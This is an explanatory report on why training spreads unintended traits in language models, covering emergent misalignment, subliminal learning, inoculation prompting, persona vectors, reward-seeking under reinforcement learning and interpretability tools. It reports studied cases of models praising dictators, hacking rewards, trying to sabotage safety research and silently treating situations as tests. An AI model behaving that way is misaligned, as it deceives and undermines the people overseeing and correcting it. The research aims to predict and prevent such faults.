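A network uses the same weights for many kinds of text, and the easiest change that fits a set of training examples often alters the model's behavior on very different subjects too. A model can therefore learn an ability from small amounts of text that a filter missed, or start praising dictators after training on a few thousand examples of bad code. Developers can stop some faults from spreading if they know in advance which ones to guard against, but they can't yet reliably predict what else a model will learn, or find all of it by inspecting the network afterwards.

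### Learning from scraps

OpenAI removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text. Much of the French was on English pages. Rathi and Radford quote an example in which an English speaker says he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not an imbecile.

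GPT-2 still learned some French. When the prompt contained a few example translations, its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5, so GPT-2 translated poorly, but French made up only 0.025% of its training data. Such small amounts of French may be unusually useful for training, because the English around a French phrase often explains it.

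A toxicity filter would have to be extremely thorough to leave less toxic text than there was French in GPT-2's training data. If it left one toxic token in 10,000 in a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, about 590 million toxic tokens would remain. That is over two gigabytes of text, more than 200 times the amount of French in GPT-2's data.

Influence functions, which IF-GUIDE used to choose the tokens it penalised, give some evidence about which pieces of training text matter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of individual tokens varied substantially within a single document, so a few tokens can account for much of a document's effect. Word order also mattered. A passage that mentions the office of first US president before the name has much more influence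 on how a model completes "The first president was" than a passage that gives the name first.

These estimates rely on an approximation around the trained model, and checking them by retraining a model of that size without the tokens would be far too expensive. Experiments that change the training of single tokens give more direct evidence. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity much more by penalising 2% of tokens than by deleting the most influential documents. Rathi and Radford reduced medical ability far more by removing tokens than by filtering documents.

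### From insecure code to praise for dictators

A model can pick up an unwanted ability from scraps of text that a filter misses, but training can also have unexpected effects when developers know exactly what is in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

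Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether an assistant ought to say it) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed before seeing the results. The second figure is therefore the better guide to how far the fault had spread.

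As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that explained it was for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Because the code was the same, the difference seems to come from what the examples imply about whoever wrote it. A programmer who slips security holes into a stranger's software is probably malicious, but a security course gives an innocent reason to write them.

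Later work produced a stronger effect with less training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with only 500 million parameters, and when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest addition to a network's weights that fine-tuning can make. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.3-70B, whose misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Steering that model towards honesty, along a direction taken from the original model, reduced the rate to 21–24%.

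The effect is therefore well established, but the measured rates are not very precise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. With a threshold of 30, for example, lowering every answer's alignment score from 31 to 29 raises the misalignment rate from zero to 100%. The rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, since a model may give dangerous advice because it has forgotten some medicine rather than out of apparent malice. To tell such cases apart, the paper's benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each model trained on harmful data with one trained on matching harmless data.

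The security-course control has also failed to replicate at least once. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on both versions of the code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure version, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the educational one, which is, if anything, the reverse of the original order. These rates are small, come from only eight questions and were scored by a different judge, so they don't overturn the original finding. But they suggest that the framing of the examples matters less, or less reliably, in some models.

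### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Training examples of bad medical advice don't specify how the model should answer questions on other subjects. A model that gives bad advice about everything fits them as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. If training usually produces the first kind of model, something about the network or the training algorithm must favour it.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why this happens. They first showed that a narrow solution exists, in which the model gives bad medical advice but behaves normally elsewhere. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce it, but penalizing the KL divergence between the new model and the original on other subjects did. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted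 back to the broad solution.

They then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. Efficiency is how low the loss on the medical examples gets for a given size of change to the weights. Stability is how little that loss rises when the researchers add random noise to the change. The broad solution did better on both. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that need only a small change, so efficiency alone could explain why it finds the broad one. The broad solution may be more efficient because it needs only one shift, toward giving bad advice, while the narrow solution also needs a way to cancel that shift whenever the subject isn't medicine.

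Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different solution. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. However, the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So the damage is uneven partly because of the model's state before that training, which developers could in principle measure.

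Training also seems to have broad effects early on, as in subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. A filter that looks for unwanted content would not catch a trait passed on this way.

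*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) followed such training over time, using teachers with various preferences. At first, students shifted in much the same ways whichever teacher they had. The shifts later became more specific, but they could still favor the wrong trait. In one group, where the teachers preferred different reds, students of the vermilion teacher eventually increased their preferences for red and scarlet more than their preference for vermilion. If training on toxic text works similarly, stopping early may produce mostly the broad effects, and training longer may still not produce the specific trait that the data was meant to teach.

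### Was the bad character already in the model?

Nadaf tested two explanations for why training on one subject changes what a model writes on others. The first is that training examples are evidence about their author. Reckless medical advice suggests a reckless person, so the model becomes more likely to write as such a person on every subject. This explanation applies the mixture of sources from the theory of prompts to training data instead of a prompt. The second is that training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and because some of those weights are also used for other subjects, the model's writing on those subjects changes as a by-product.

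Nadaf looked for a reckless character in the original model by having it read the same reply twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as cautious. Since only the description changed, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including programming and sports, and found four main directions of difference in each. The directions from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

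That ratio is less impressive given that directions for formal and casual style overlapped even more. But about 82% of the shared character directions lay outside the shared style directions, so the model was representing more than tone of voice.

Nadaf then removed the character directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the character directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields also produced more broad misalignment than Nadaf's controls could explain. The evidence explanation predicts this, because recklessness about four subjects is stronger evidence about a person's character than a longer record of recklessness about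 one.

But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data was meant to teach. The model may have avoided the broad fault only because it could no longer learn the bad advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the narrow behaviour and the broad fault share a mechanism, but it does not show that a developer can have one without the other. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step are also hard to interpret. A step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the educational version did, but a step on harmless chat pushed it more than either.

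Attempts to repair models after training were less successful. Nadaf edited the weights of misaligned models in three ways, but the tendency survived each time. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the activity carrying the tendency re-formed in the directions Nadaf had cleared. All these results come from a single model, and the original had already been through post-training, so we can't tell from them whether the reckless character came from web text or from a later stage.

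### Asking for the fault to keep it from spreading

The security-course control suggests a remedy. If an innocent explanation stops insecure code from worsening the model's other behavior, a developer could add one to any flawed data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and, separately, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues published this idea in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. They put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, then left it out when they used the model.

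In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model mostly answered English questions in English, but still in capitals. They also trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. These models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment on other subjects.

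The arithmetic of the loss helps to explain this. If $z_w$ is the raw score of the correct token and $p_w$ is its probability, the training signal on that score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} = p_w - 1$$

If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.05 in the forum post that begins "The referee is an idiot", the training signal has a strength of 0.95. If an instruction to write a rude comment about football raises the probability to 0.6, the strength falls to 0.4. Because the request already accounts for much of the rudeness, training does less to make the model ruder in general. The model can also associate much of what it does learn with the request, as it associates abuse with the bad label in conditional training.

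This predicts that instructions that strongly bring out the trait before training should protect best, and Wichers and colleagues found roughly that. In a test close to this report's subject, they trained a model on rude replies from a Reddit debating forum, with an instruction to be mean and disrespectful, so that it would learn to argue persuasively without becoming abusive in ordinary use.

The largest published effect comes from reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on Anthropic's own programming tasks. Learning to cheat led the model to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling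 the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of its attempts at the programming tasks.

So inoculation limits the spread of a fault but may leave the fault itself unchanged. Ward and colleagues tried to stop the cheating itself in experiments with number puzzles. The best of several inoculation prompts reduced cheating but didn't end it, and it improved performance on the real task less than their routing method did. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, the two methods did about equally well, possibly because the other half gave the model practice at solving puzzles without cheating. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

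A side effect of the method is that a user who writes something like the training instruction may get the behaviour back. Developers also have to notice the trait and be able to describe it before they can use the method. That is realistic for insults, but much less so for the association between African American English and rudeness, which people overlooked even when they were rating models' answers.

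### Steering towards a trait during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea inside the network. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started with a short description of a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Software used the description to write one instruction asking for the trait and another asking for its opposite. The persona vector is the average difference in the model's internal activity between answers given under the two instructions.

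During fine-tuning on flawed data, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the internal state, as in activation steering, and stops when training ends. Because the vector already pushes the model towards the trait the data would teach, such as evil, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. Chen and colleagues found that this limited the growth of the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering the finished model away from them. Nadaf did the opposite and removed the relevant directions during training. In both cases, changing the weights to express the trait would do little to improve the model's fit to the data.

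Persona vectors can also help predict how a dataset will change a model. How far a model shifted along a vector during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly it showed the trait afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Chen and colleagues could also estimate this shift before training by comparing the answers in the dataset with the model's own answers. This method flagged harmful examples that a language-model filter had missed. A developer could use a vector for contempt in the same way to find politely worded prejudice that a toxicity classifier misses, although nobody seems to have tested this.

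Preventative steering had the same limits as inoculation in Ward and colleagues' puzzles. They computed a vector for cheating from examples with and without cheating, then added the vector throughout reinforcement learning. The model cheated less but did not stop, and it improved less at the task than it did with routing. A fixed vector represents an average of the cheating seen at the start, so it may fit less well as the model changes.

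### Which traits will reinforcement learning spread?

Inoculation and preventative steering both require a developer to name the trait first. With a theory of which traits spread, developers would know where to look. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

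A simple calculation, separate from theirs, shows why variety could matter. Suppose each task has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts at 1 in a million. Suppose also that spending all of training on tasks where a strategy works multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With only one task, both weights grow by that factor, so the trick's weight stays 10,000 times as large as the general strategy's. With 20 tasks, each trick gets a twentieth of the training, so its weight grows by a factor of only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, to about 0.016. The general strategy works in every task, so its weight grows to about 0.022 and overtakes each trick's, even in the trick's own task.

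*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. If reward-seeking starts out rarer, enough extra variety still lets it dominate by the end of training. When initial frequency and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Developers want variety because it makes a model more widely useful, so this pressure would be hard to avoid.

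Evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one model from different points in its reinforcement learning and taught them that its grader would reward one thing while another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Versions with more reinforcement learning were more likely to follow the grader. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But this was a course project on one family of models, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for the effect to show. The theory can explain either result fairly easily, so it is hard to use for prediction until someone varies those conditions deliberately.

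If the theory is right, it also applies to politeness. Training that rewards a low toxicity score in many settings might teach a model either to be civil or to satisfy the classifier. Both would earn the same reward wherever the classifier is correct.

### Looking inside the finished network

Developers would depend less on predicting what a network will learn if they could see everything it had learned. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier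 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less about how it reached an answer. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. Automated investigators with this tool were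 also better at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description could in principle help rebuild the numbers through a coincidence of wording, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

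Much of the research on toxicity inside models relies on probes and sparse autoencoders, and its results call for caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods, including these two, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show it responding to human emotions.) A probe result alone is weaker evidence than an experiment in which changing a particular direction inside the model alters its behaviour as expected and changing random directions does not. Nadaf's main experiments had such controls.

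Cammarata takes a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space, an idea illustrated by the overlapping features in Li and colleagues' toy network. From early checks on Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. When a neuron seems to do several things, they have usually grown out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

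Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If it holds up, the side effects of training should be less arbitrary than many people fear, because the concepts that share a neuron are related. Control would still not be easy, because hostility towards a group and knowledge about the group are also related and so could share neurons. Even a developer who knew what each neuron does would need more information to predict which neurons the next round of training will change.

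### Are these limits fundamental?

One view is that a network that learned each thing separately would be a poor language model. Models predict new text well because they apply what they learned in one place to another, and good prediction includes inferring the author's character from a few sentences. Developers also depend on this generalisation, because no training set can contain every possible insult, and a model that learned to avoid only the listed ones could still write others. On this view, emergent misalignment is a side effect of the generalisation that makes post-training work.

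The opposing view is that ordinary training contains nothing that would keep a lesson narrow. Turner, Soligo and colleagues' narrow solution supports this by showing that the same network can learn the bad medical advice without the broader changes, and so does the effect of adding a single instruction during training. Developers have trained most large models to predict everything in their data and only then tried to separate what the models learned, so failures of these attempts are weak evidence of what a model designed for separation could do. Routing experiments are early attempts at such a design, though mostly on small models.

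The evidence favours the second view for faults that a developer can name, because a narrow solution often exists, even if it requires extra training, some loss of performance, or a penalty that has to stay in place. For faults that nobody has thought of, the first view is currently closer to the truth. A KL penalty protects only the subjects on which the developer measures it, and developers have to name a trait to write an inoculation prompt and describe one to build a persona vector. Better theories of what spreads could help developers foresee more faults, but so far researchers have found most of the unforeseen ones by training a model and being surprised by the result.
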